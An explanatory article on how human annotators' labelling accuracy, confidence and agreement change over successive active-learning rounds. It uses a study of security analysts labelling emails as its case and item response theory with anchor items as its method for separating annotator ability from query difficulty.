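# How human labelling accuracy changes over successive rounds of harder queries

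## Labelling in rounds: how it works and what can go wrong

Many machine-learning models learn from examples that people have labelled, such as an email tagged "suspicious" or "normal", or a photograph tagged with the name of the bird in it. Labelling takes time. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that marking the individual sounds in one minute of recorded speech can take nearly seven hours. Active learning aims to reduce the number of labels needed. The model selects the items that people label, usually a batch at a time, and engineers retrain it after each batch.

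An annotator is a person who supplies labels, and a query is an item that the model selects for labelling. Research on active learning has mostly concerned the model and how few labels it needs, but annotators change too. By the eighth batch they have spent hours on the task and formed habits, and the items may look quite different from the ones they started with. It is harder than it looks to tell whether their labels are still as good as they were in the first batch.

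### The loop

*On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) describes the usual process, which starts with a large pool of unlabelled items. Annotators label a small "seed" set, and engineers train a first model on it and check the model against a separate test set. A selection rule, often based on the model's own predictions, then picks a batch of queries from the pool. Annotators label the batch, and the engineers retrain the model on all the labels collected so far. They stop if the model does well enough or the money has run out. Otherwise they repeat the cycle from the selection step, using the retrained model. Each cycle is called a round.

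*ALTO* (2026) collected labels in rounds for a corpus on technology-facilitated gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili. The first French batch held 100 items, which a clustering method picked for variety. The second held another 100, the third 194, and the later batches a total of 632. From the third batch on, the selection rule combined variety with a language model's uncertainty. The early French items were therefore spread across the pool, while most of the later ones were chosen partly because the model was uncertain about their labels.

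A wrong label in the training set shifts the model's predictions, which partly determine which items the annotators see next.

### Choosing the items the model finds hardest

The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the items on which the model's own prediction is least certain. Its simplest version, least-confidence sampling, gives each item a score:

uncertainty = 1 − P(most likely class)

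Chung, Wang and colleagues (2023) work through an example with three classes in *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity*. If the model gives an item the probabilities 0.15, 0.65 and 0.20, its uncertainty is one minus the highest probability, or 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. An item with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would score only 0.02 and stay in the pool. One with 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would score 0.66, close to the maximum for three classes, and go to an annotator at once.

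The formula uses only the probability of the most likely class. Margin sampling uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes (0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 in the example) and picks the items where that gap is smallest. Entropy sampling uses the probabilities of all the classes. With only two classes, all three rules pick the items whose probabilities are closest to one half.

Settles illustrates the benefit of this with a toy example. He generated 400 points in two clusters and trained a simple classifier on 30 of them. It sorted the rest with 70 per cent accuracy when the 30 were chosen at random and 90 per cent when they were chosen by uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling did better because points near the boundary between the clusters carry more information about where it lies.

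In that illustration every label was right, because the computer generated the points from known clusters. Much of the field has also assumed perfect labels. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes the traditional set-up as having a single all-knowing annotator who never gets tired. Margatina and Aletras point out that academic experiments tend to build this in, since researchers rarely pay for new labels. Instead, they take a labelled data set, hide the labels, and reveal each one when the model selects that item. This simulated annotator cannot tire, learn or lose interest, and takes the same time on every item. Researchers can use such a simulation to compare selection rules, but not to find out how those rules affect human annotators.

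There is good reason to expect harder queries to affect labelling accuracy. Margatina and Aletras note that items that are hard for the classifier are often hard for humans too. Chung and colleagues, who had security analysts screen emails in rounds, expected the same overlap and added that a steady supply of such cases can be frustrating. The overlap is only partial. A sarcastic remark may be hard for a model to classify but obvious to any reader, and an early model, trained on a few dozen examples, may be uncertain about nearly every item.

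### Preference ratings are a loop too

A label can also be a choice between two answers. Developers of language models show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores individual answers, to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater (an annotator who compares answers) prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so equal scores give 50 per cent and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If they collect new comparisons on the new model's answers, the raters' judgements in one round have helped to shape what they judge in the next. These comparisons can be difficult even if nobody selects them for difficulty, because it can be hard to choose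 between two good answers.

### Accuracy, confidence, calibration and agreement

Accuracy is the share of an annotator's labels that are correct, but it is hard to know which labels are correct. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) observe in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that if the true label were available for every item, nobody would need annotators. Projects therefore measure accuracy against a substitute, often a set of "gold" labels from experts for some of the items. Experts also make mistakes, presumably more often on hard items, so some of an annotator's apparent mistakes in a late round may be errors in the gold labels.

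Confidence is how sure the annotator claims to be, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Calibration is the match between that claim and the results. Take all the labels to which an annotator attached 90 per cent confidence: if about 90 per cent of them are correct, the annotator is well calibrated at that level, and if only 70 per cent are, the annotator is overconfident by 20 points. Accuracy and calibration can part ways. Someone whose accuracy drops from 90 to 60 per cent, and whose confidence drops with it, is still perfectly calibrated, and a project can discount those labels or send the items to a second person. Someone who drops to 60 per cent and still feels 90 per cent sure does more damage, because nothing flags the bad labels. (Chung and colleagues use the word differently: they ask whether a model predicts better when it learns from labels that experts gave with more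 confidence.)

Agreement can be measured without an answer key, which explains much of its popularity. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same item the same label. Intra-annotator agreement is how often one person gives the same item the same label on two occasions. Few studies report intra-annotator agreement. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found it in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research. This is unfortunate for studying change over time, because only repeating the same item shows directly whether a person would still label it the same way.

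Two people can also agree by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, gives as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two annotators sort 100 emails into "normal" and "suspicious" and disagree on 12 of them. How good that is depends on the mix of labels:

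| | Each calls 10 of 100 suspicious | Each calls 50 of 100 suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "normal" | 84 | 44 |
| Both choose "suspicious" | 4 | 44 |
| They disagree | 12 | 12 |
| Observed agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

In the left-hand column, the two annotators would agree on 82 emails even if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates, so 88 is only a modest improvement. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, but when one label dominates, it can be low or unstable even though the annotators nearly always match. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) handles this problem by reporting raw agreement alongside kappa. In active learning, the mix of labels may well shift from round to round as the selection rule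 moves through the pool, so kappa can rise or fall even when the annotators work exactly as before.

High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are accurate. Harvey and colleagues stress that annotators can all misread a vague instruction in the same way.

### Why measured accuracy might fall

Even if a project has a trustworthy answer key, lower accuracy in late rounds than in early ones could have several quite different causes.

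The items may be harder, meaning that a person of given ability is more likely to mislabel them. Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the label, from impossibility, where the item lacks the necessary information. Better instructions can fix ambiguity, but more care will not help when, for example, an email is missing the part needed to label it.

Or the annotators may be tired. Strictly defined, fatigue is a temporary fall in performance caused by time spent on the task, with the difficulty of the items held constant. A break should undo at least part of it, so labelling eight batches in an afternoon is a very different test from labelling eight batches over eight weeks.

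An annotator's standards can change even when their effort and alertness stay the same. After seeing hundreds of abusive messages, an annotator may stop marking the milder ones, or may start to notice hints they used to miss. A systematic change in how a person labels the same kind of item is called drift, whatever its cause. Drift counts as error when labels are scored against a fixed answer key, even if the annotator is applying the new standard consistently.

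Disengagement is easy to confuse with fatigue. Unlike a tired annotator, who tries and fails, a disengaged one has stopped trying, perhaps out of boredom or because the pay is the same either way. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes an "autopilot" pattern, in which an annotator repeatedly gives the same label without deliberation, and looks for it by measuring the length of runs of identical labels. The paper treats this pattern as a symptom of fatigue, but boredom could produce the same runs, and so could a batch with many items of one class.

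How much disengagement lowers accuracy depends on the guess rate, which is the accuracy a person would reach without using any information in the item. If 90 per cent of emails are normal, an annotator who marks every one "normal" without reading it scores 90 per cent. If only half the emails in a later batch are normal, the same behaviour scores 50 per cent. Accuracy would drop in the later round even though the annotator had stopped reading long before it.

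Measured accuracy can vary between batches through sampling noise alone, even if no annotator has changed. If an annotator gets 80 per cent of such items right in the long run, their score on a batch of 20 will fall between 13 and 19 (65 to 95 per cent) about nineteen times in twenty. A drop from 85 to 70 per cent between two batches of that size is therefore little evidence of a real change. With 200 items per batch, the range narrows to roughly 74 to 86 per cent, and the same drop would need explaining.

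Annotators can also improve as they get to know the material and the instructions. Herde and colleagues accordingly allow for performance to rise with learning and fall with exhaustion or boredom. Measured accuracy can therefore stay flat because opposing effects cancel out, for example if harder items lower an annotator's accuracy by ten points and practice raises it by ten.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into parts due to the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies (such as expertise or strictness), and conditions that vary from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness or distraction. It calls the last part "situational noise", which is different from chance variation in a small batch. Learning and drift don't fit this scheme because they build up over time. The scheme is useful for rounds partly because it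 makes this gap easy to see. In a model with no separate term for slow change, the effects of learning and drift will show up as something else.

### Difficulty and time rise together

In an ordinary labelling project, with items in random order, late items are on average as hard as early ones, so if accuracy falls, difficulty is probably not the cause. With uncertainty sampling, items get harder in later rounds if the selection rule works as intended and the model's hard cases are also hard for people. Annotators have also spent more time on the task by then, so a plot of accuracy against rounds cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of time on the task.

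If an annotator's accuracy falls from 90 per cent in the first round to 75 per cent in the eighth, those two scores alone can't identify the cause. Harder items might account for all 15 points, or the items might be no harder and fatigue might have caused the whole drop. Harder items could also have lowered accuracy by 25 points while learning raised it by 10. These explanations call for different remedies, such as easier queries, shorter sessions or no change to the schedule.

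Adding more rounds of the same kind does not separate the effects of time and difficulty, because both increase together. Researchers can separate them by placing anchor items, whose difficulty is known or fixed, in both early and late rounds, or by mixing some randomly chosen items into every batch. If accuracy on those items also falls, harder queries cannot be the whole explanation, though fatigue, drift and disengagement would all remain possible causes.

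## Ten security analysts over ten rounds of labelling

Chung and colleagues are among the few researchers who have followed working experts through many rounds of active learning. They asked security analysts at a large financial company to check outgoing emails for signs that employees were leaking confidential data. *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024) covers an eight-round study, first published in 2023, and a new ten-round study. In the ten-round study, the analysts' confidence fell under one of the two rules for choosing emails, and a weaker group of analysts got most of their labels wrong. The team links these results to the emails getting harder over the rounds, but other explanations, some of them simpler, also fit the data.

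### Labelling emails without reading them

The analysts looked for "anomalies", emails that broke company policy, such as those that employees sent to their own private addresses. Privacy rules kept the analysts from opening the emails or attachments, so they used the subject line, the names and sizes of the attached files and some details about the sender to decide whether an email deserved a closer look. A separate team with higher clearance, which could read everything, prepared the answer key for testing the models.

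Some labels were bound to be guesses, because an email with the subject "holiday photos" might contain holiday photos or a list of customers, and even a careful analyst couldn't tell which. Before the study, one analyst spent about two working days a week doing this job by hand. An outside vendor had tried to automate it using the company's existing labels, but 96 per cent of the resulting alarms were false. Chung and colleagues suspected that poor labels were partly to blame.

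### Eight rounds with falling agreement

The ten analysts in the eight-round study were everyone in the work group with the necessary expertise. Each labelled 20 emails a round and rated their confidence in every label from 0 to 10. Of the 20 emails, 14 were those the model ranked as most likely to be anomalies, 3 were chosen because the model's predictions for them were uncertain (uncertainty sampling), and 3 were random. The team chose this mix partly because they thought analysts would find reviewing real anomalies more motivating.

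The analysts spent about ten and a half minutes on each round, and the eight rounds took several weeks. Fatigue from long sessions is therefore unlikely to explain any change, and waning interest is a more plausible cause. When asked whether they had trouble staying motivated, the analysts gave answers that averaged 4.7 out of 10 and varied widely.

Five of the analysts trained one model together and labelled the same 20 emails each round, so their labels can be compared directly. Their agreement tended to fall over the eight rounds. Chung and colleagues note that the analysts got no feedback and did not consult each other, and that some may have lost motivation more than others. However, eight of the ten analysts said in the closing questionnaire that they had become better at the task.

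The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two annotators. The team calculated it for the plain labels too, but the decline they describe was in agreement on a set of scores. Each score combined a label with its confidence rating, to show how likely the email was to be an anomaly:

- for the label "normal", score = 10 − confidence
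- for the label "anomaly", score = (confidence + 10) / 2, rounded to a whole number

These scores can hide disagreement about labels or make analysts seem to disagree when they don't. If one analyst calls an email normal with confidence 2 and another calls it an anomaly with confidence 6, both get a score of 8. If two analysts both call it normal, with confidence 9 and 3, their scores are 1 and 7. A "normal" label with no confidence gets a 10, the same as an "anomaly" label with complete confidence. Agreement on these scores could therefore fall because the analysts' confidence ratings differed more, even if they gave the same labels as before.

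The share of the model's 14 top suspects that the analysts labelled as anomalies also rose, from 16 per cent in each of the first three rounds to 31 per cent in the eighth. If nothing had changed, a trend this strong would appear by chance about 2 per cent of the time (p = 0.02). Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was improving. The trend does suggest that the model was getting better at predicting what analysts would flag, but it would look the same if the model had learned their mistakes. The share would also rise if the analysts had relaxed their standards or if the later emails were more suspicious, which they could have been because each round drew on a different part of two weeks' traffic.

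The three random emails in each batch could have helped separate these explanations, because the model did not choose them. But three emails per round are far too few to show a trend in one person's accuracy.

Comparing emails within rounds is more informative, because every round included both emails the model was uncertain about and its top suspects, so time on the task can't explain differences between them. Among the emails that the five-person group labelled as anomalies, the analysts were less confident about the ones the model was uncertain about, and their ratings varied more. This is the best evidence in the eight-round study that a model's hard cases feel hard to people too, though it concerns confidence, not accuracy.

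The study judged the analysts' labels indirectly, by how well the resulting models did on the test emails, and did not track the analysts' accuracy round by round. It scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when a model finds more anomalies with fewer false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best model, which one analyst trained alone, scored 0.81. The models from the other two analysts who worked alone scored 0.73 and 0.74, and the five-person group's model scored 0.72, so the advantage of working alone came mostly from one person.

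That analyst's model also tended to improve more after rounds in which the analyst was more confident (r = 0.83, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). For the other five models together, the correlation was 0.24 and could easily have been chance (p = 0.10). The 0.83 correlation comes from only eight rounds, and the chance that at least one of the six models would show such a correlation by luck is about 6 per cent. *Maximizing Information Gain* gives different correlations and a different AUPRC for the same study, so the exact values deserve little weight.

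### Two rules for choosing the next emails

The ten-round study again had ten analysts. It compared two selection rules, one of which took the analysts' confidence into account.

The rule that ignored confidence was ranked batch mode. If a model simply picks the 20 emails it is least certain about, many of them may be near-copies of each other, and 20 labels will then teach it little more than one. Ranked batch mode avoids this by also rewarding emails that differ from those already labelled. The documentation of a Python library for active learning, modAL's *Ranked batch-mode sampling*, gives the score as

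score = α × (1 − similarity) + (1 − α) × uncertainty

Similarity is how closely an email resembles its nearest match among the labelled emails, so 1 − similarity is high for an unfamiliar email. Uncertainty is the model's own uncertainty about the label. The weight α decides how much each part counts, and it depends on how much of the pool is still unlabelled:

α = unlabelled emails / (unlabelled emails + labelled emails)

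At the start, α is close to 1 and the rule mostly selects unfamiliar emails. As labels accumulate, α shrinks and the rule gives more weight to uncertainty. To fill a batch, the rule adds the highest-scoring email, treats it as already labelled, recalculates the scores and picks the next.

The confidence-based rule, EDIG, takes the analyst into account as well:

expected gain = model's uncertainty − analyst's expected uncertainty

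Suppose the model's uncertainty is 0.45 for each of two emails, and an analyst's expected uncertainty is 0.10 for the first and 0.40 for the second. Subtracting these from 0.45 gives expected gains of 0.35 and 0.05, so the first email is the better query. The team estimated the analysts' uncertainty from their confidence ratings. The rule follows from Chung and colleagues' argument in the 2023 paper that a label is most useful when the model is unsure and the analyst is sure. If both are unsure, the label is likely to be noise.

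Unlike ordinary uncertainty sampling, EDIG therefore selects emails that are hard for the model but easy for the analyst, which should protect analysts from the hardest queries. This can only work if confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

### Why confidence fell under one rule

Under EDIG, the analysts' average confidence fell over the ten rounds (r = −0.74, p = 0.014). *Maximizing Information Gain* found no significant trend under ranked batch mode. Confidence ended near 60 per cent under both rules.

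The correlation of −0.74 is calculated from only ten numbers, one average for each round, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. The direction of the trend is reasonably secure, but its strength is uncertain. The evidence for a difference between the rules is weaker still. The trend was significant under one rule and not under the other, but this does not establish that the two trends differ, because ranked batch mode could have produced a milder decline that ten rounds were too few to detect.

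If the contrast is real, it is evidence against fatigue and boredom as explanations, because they should have lowered confidence under both rules. EDIG may instead have used up the easy emails. It favours emails that analysts feel sure about, so it would tend to pick those first. Later batches would then contain more ordinary emails, and confidence would fall towards its level under the other rule, which would explain why the two rules ended with similar confidence. The emails would then have become harder for the analysts, but only compared with an unusually easy start.

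### Did the emails get harder?

The 2024 paper plots a "weighted" uncertainty to show how the selected emails changed over the rounds. The weight is a problem because it includes the factor 1 − α, which grows with every label. An email's weighted uncertainty would therefore rise even if the model remained just as unsure about it.

How much it would rise depends on the size of the pool, which the 2024 paper does not state. Kongmanee, Chignell and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning of Distributional Properties can Supplement Human Labeling*, used a set of 672 redacted emails from the same company, of which 62 per cent were anomalies. The two teams overlap, and about 60 per cent of the emails in the ten-round study were anomalies, so it was probably the same set. Kongmanee and colleagues also mention that 20 emails was the largest batch that had proved practical with the company's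 analysts. If the model started with 20 labelled emails and gained 20 more each round, the weights would have changed like this:

| Round | Emails already labelled | α | 1 − α | Weighted uncertainty if the model's uncertainty is always 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Weighted uncertainty rises tenfold in the last column, although the model's unweighted uncertainty stays the same. If the researchers held back a fifth of the emails for testing, as Kongmanee and colleagues did, 1 − α would go from 0.04 to 0.37, a similar rise. A rising curve in the plot therefore doesn't show that the emails got harder. The unweighted uncertainty would be more informative, though it would still reflect how hard the emails are for the model, not for the analyst.

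The same figures suggest that ranked batch mode never concentrated on uncertain emails during the ten rounds. For example, in round 1 an unfamiliar email (similarity 0.30) with low uncertainty (0.05) would score 0.68, while a more familiar email (similarity 0.60) with the maximum uncertainty for two classes (0.50) would score 0.40. In round 10 the unfamiliar email would still score higher, by 0.51 to 0.43. The uncertain email would score higher only once people had labelled more than 40 per cent of the pool, or about 270 emails, and the study would have stopped before that. The shift would be even slower with a larger pool. Among 40,000 emails, roughly the number available for each round of the eight-round study, 200 labels would lower α only to 0.995.

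This may be why confidence showed no clear trend under ranked batch mode. The rule is supposed to shift from choosing varied queries to choosing uncertain ones, but in ten rounds it could have shifted only part of the way. The study may therefore be weak evidence of how people respond when a model sends them its hardest cases.

### The stronger and weaker analysts

The 2024 paper also divides the analysts into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger group's accuracy declined over the rounds. The weaker group's accuracy was below 50 per cent in most rounds and close to 50 per cent in the last.

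The researchers formed these groups after the study, by the final score of each analyst's model. A model that learns from inaccurate labels will usually score badly, so dividing analysts by model score also divides them by accuracy. Some gap in accuracy between the groups was almost certain, even if the analysts had been equally skilled. Suppose ten people each label 200 emails, with a 50 per cent chance of getting any one right. If the six highest scorers form one group and the four lowest form another, the groups will differ by about 5 percentage points on average through luck alone. To show that the groups differed in skill, the researchers would have had to form them from a separate test, ideally before the first round.

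The decline in the stronger group is also uncertain because it was not significant by one test (p = 0.137) but highly significant by another (p < 0.001). The reported p-values suggest that the groups had six and four members, so one or two people could have produced much of the trend. Repeated scores from one person also tend to be similar, and a test that treats them as independent will make a trend look more certain than it is. It is safest to conclude only that the stronger analysts may have become less accurate. If they did, the cause could have been harder emails, lost interest or a change in their standards.

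The weaker group scored below 50 per cent for most of the study. Analysts who found the emails too hard might have guessed, but guessing between two answers would give an accuracy of about 50 per cent. A few scores below that could be bad luck, but a long run of them suggests that something was pushing the analysts towards the wrong answer.

The most likely explanation is that the analysts tended to call emails normal. At an ordinary company most emails are harmless, and the analysts in the eight-round study flagged fewer than a third of even the emails the model ranked as most suspicious. In the ten-round study about 60 per cent of the emails were anomalies, so someone who could tell nothing from the subject lines but labelled most emails "normal" would score between 40 and 50 per cent. The rise towards 50 per cent in the last round could then mean that these analysts had started to flag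 more emails. They might have been adapting to the unusually high share of anomalies, which would be a kind of learning, even though their accuracy was still close to chance.

Misleading emails may have contributed too. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found items in each of its data sets that every annotator had mislabelled. In one case, nine annotators put a world-news item under "Business" and the tenth put it under "Sports". According to the paper, asking more people doesn't help with such items, because they make the same mistake. An email with a harmless subject line and a confidential attachment could similarly fool a whole team of analysts.

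These two explanations call for different remedies. Telling the analysts roughly how many anomalies to expect could correct a tendency to say "normal", but it would not help them recognise a misleading email. The researchers could distinguish between the explanations by counting the two types of error separately. A bias towards "normal" would produce many missed anomalies and few false alarms across all sorts of emails, while misleading emails would lead nearly everyone to make errors on the same few items.

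### Were the weaker analysts unaware of their mistakes?

In the ten-round study, higher confidence went with lower accuracy (r = −0.55). The 2024 paper connects this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises the original argument as being that people need the same skills to do a task well and to recognise when someone has done it well. By this argument, a weak analyst would lack the knowledge to notice their own errors.

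If this is right, it is a serious problem for active learning with EDIG, which relies on confidence to find the emails that an analyst can label correctly. If an analyst is most confident when wrong, EDIG will pick the emails they are likely to mislabel, and the model will learn from those mistakes. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites the Dunning–Kruger effect as a reason for caution about confidence scores, and adds that unskilled annotators may be dishonest about how sure they are.

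Many researchers doubt the Dunning–Kruger explanation, however. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argue that statistics can account for the pattern even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging their own ability. If every analyst expects to get 60 per cent right and their actual scores range from 45 to 75 per cent, the lowest scorer overestimates by 15 points and the highest underestimates by 15, though both made the same guess. The limits of the scale also matter, because someone who scores zero can err only by overestimating their result.

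Luck adds to the effect. Some of the lowest scorers were unlucky on the day, and their self-estimates may have been reasonable for their usual performance. If researchers use the same test to identify the unskilled and to calculate how far they overestimated themselves, bad luck will look like overconfidence. *Skill and self-knowledge* avoided this by measuring skill on a separate set of trials. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more (r = −0.53 when they compared themselves with others and −0.42 when they estimated their own scores), but differences in performance accounted for nearly all of this, and differences in self-insight for almost none.

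*Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* argues that some of the original experiments, along with later ones, count against a purely statistical explanation of the effect. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) suggests that the effect may follow from a more general one, in which people are more overconfident on hard tasks than on easy ones. The same task is harder for an unskilled person than for a skilled one, so the unskilled person would be more overconfident on it. If so, harder queries could make even the best analysts overconfident.

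The statistical objection does not fully explain the analysts' results. It applies when researchers compare people's scores with their errors in estimating those scores, because the score is part of both. The correlation of −0.55 is directly between confidence and accuracy. Random noise in either would pull that correlation towards zero, but would not make it negative.

The correlation of −0.55 means that confidence was higher where accuracy was lower. This is more extreme than the classic Dunning–Kruger result, in which poor performers rated themselves about as highly as good performers did, so it needs stronger evidence. If the correlation rests on ten points, as the one between confidence and round does, chance alone would produce one at least this far from zero about one time in ten.

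If the correlation is real, a preference for the label "normal" could explain it. In the eight-round study, Chung and colleagues found that analysts were generally more confident when they called an email normal than when they called it an anomaly. If the same was true in the ten-round study, where most emails were anomalies, an analyst who labelled nearly everything "normal" would have been more confident but less accurate than a colleague who flagged more emails. Confidence and accuracy would then be negatively related even if both analysts understood their own abilities equally well.

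The researchers could test this with the existing data by calculating the correlation separately for "normal" and "anomaly" labels. If the correlation disappeared within each type of label, the analysts' preference for "normal" would be enough to explain it. If it remained, poor self-knowledge would become more plausible, and training might help. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes that in the original Dunning–Kruger experiments, teaching people the skill also made them much better at judging their own performance.

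## How to tell learning from guessing

When there are two possible labels, an accuracy close to 50 per cent, like that of the weaker email analysts in their last round, suggests guessing. But someone who is improving can score just as low if the queries get harder faster than they improve. Exam boards face a similar problem when they compare candidates who sat different papers. Their main tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the person's ability and the item's difficulty.

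### A model of ability, difficulty and guessing

Bjermo, Fackle Fornius and Miller (2024), in *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test*, apply the three-parameter model to an admissions test that about 40,000 people sit twice a year:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty share one scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1. The other two symbols describe the item:

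- c is the guessing parameter, the chance that someone with very low ability gets the item right.
- a is the discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success climbs as ability overtakes difficulty.

Four items from the Swedish test had values of c between 0.11 and 0.20 and values of a between 0.86 and 2.17, so items can differ considerably in ways other than difficulty. Simpler versions of the model ignore some of these differences. Setting c to 0 gives the two-parameter model, and also fixing a at 1 gives the Rasch model (*Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory*, 2025).

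For labels with two classes, c = 0.5 is the natural starting point. Take a = 1, and suppose that an annotator with an ability of 0.5 gets queries of difficulty −1 in the first round. The gap is 1.5, and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.91. The table follows the annotator over four rounds as difficulty rises to 2:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of queries | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
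| Accuracy if ability stays at 0.5 | 91% | 81% | 69% | 59% |
| Accuracy if ability rises steadily to 1.5 | 91% | 85% | 77% | 69% |

Accuracy falls by 32 points if the annotator's ability stays the same, even without fatigue, and by 22 points if ability rises by a full unit. A full unit is a large gain, enough to raise accuracy from 75 to 87 per cent on an item whose difficulty matches the annotator's starting ability. A project manager who saw only the scores would still conclude that this annotator was getting worse.

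### Why accuracy can't separate ability from difficulty

The formula uses ability and difficulty only through the gap between them. If both go up by 1, the gap stays the same and so does every predicted score. Many different histories therefore fit the same results. In each column below, accuracy on the queries falls from 91 to 69 per cent:

| | Annotator improves | No change | Annotator gets worse |
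|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, first to last round | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to −0.5 |
| Difficulty of queries | −1 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| Accuracy on queries | 91% to 69% | 91% to 69% | 91% to 69% |
| Accuracy on anchor items of difficulty 0 | 81% to 91% | 81% to 81% | 81% to 69% |

Collecting more labels, even a million per round, would only measure the gap more precisely. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, makes the same point about exams, where scoring 80 per cent on an easy paper is a different achievement from scoring 80 per cent on a hard one. Researchers have to fix the scale's zero point and unit with something from outside the data.

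Keeping the same annotators throughout is not enough either. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* notes that giving the same people two tests controls for stable differences between people but not for changes in their ability between sittings. In ordinary active learning, each query goes to an annotator only once, so we can't tell how the same person would have labelled it in another round.

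### Anchor items and random items

The bottom row of the table shows that anchor items distinguish the three histories when the queries don't. The difficulty of anchor items stays at 0, so any change in accuracy on them must come from the annotator or from chance.

*Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* (McManus, Chis and colleagues, 2014) describes how the board that runs the United Kingdom's long-running membership exam for physicians stopped relying on examiners to judge how hard each exam paper was. The board analysed the sittings from 2004 to mid-2008 together, used the questions they shared to put every question on one scale, and set the pass mark at 521 points. For the next sitting, it reused some of those questions as anchors, estimated the new questions' difficulty relative to them, and calculated the percentage of correct answers equivalent to 521 on that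 paper. A labelling project could put its queries on a common scale in the same way.

A project can also assign some items to rounds at random. Their average difficulty will then differ between rounds only by chance, so nobody has to estimate it. Similarly, *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* says that exam scores from separate groups need linking unless the groups can be assumed to be alike. In active learning, the project should set the random items aside before the first round, because the selection rule keeps removing uncertain items from the pool. A random draw in round eight may therefore be easier than one from the original pool.

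A common rule of thumb is that anchors should make up about 20 per cent of a test. Fischer, Rohm and colleagues checked this in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* (2021) by simulating four 25-item tests taken by 500 or 3,000 people whose ability grew over time. When the items fitted the Rasch model, even three anchors were enough to recover the average growth well. When the items varied moderately in discrimination, the estimates tended to be too low unless the tests shared nine anchors (36 per cent), although the error always stayed below 10 per cent. Ten annotators give far less information about each anchor than 500 test-takers, so these percentages are a rough guide at best.

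Anchors only work if their difficulty is stable. According to *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), researchers who compare items only with each other can't detect a shift that affects all of them equally. They need at least one item they know hasn't changed. Annotators may remember an anchor and find it easier when they see it again, so memory can be mistaken for learning. Using new items of the same measured difficulty avoids this. Anchors should also vary in difficulty, since one that everybody gets right in the first round can't show improvement.

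### What a guesser would score

To decide whether someone is guessing, a project needs to know what guessing would score. Suppose a share p of the items are positive (anomalies, for example), and an annotator calls a share q of them positive without looking at the content. The annotator is right about a positive item with probability q and about a negative one with probability 1 − q. Weighting these by how common each class is gives

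guess rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which is the same as

guess rate = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5)

The right baseline for guessing is 50 per cent if the classes are balanced or the annotator uses both labels equally often. Otherwise, the baseline is above 50 per cent when the annotator favours the more common label and below it when they favour the rarer one. If 60 per cent of emails are anomalies, an annotator who flags 20 per cent of emails at random would score 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44 per cent. If only 10 per cent are anomalies, the same annotator would score 74 per cent.

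For a given p, the guess rate is linear in q, so a guesser scores highest by giving every item the more common label. With 10 per cent anomalies, this scores 90 per cent, whereas flagging a random 10 per cent of items scores 82 per cent. A careful annotator with 85 per cent accuracy would score lower than someone who labels everything normal, but their labels could still be much more useful, because labelling everything normal never finds an anomaly.

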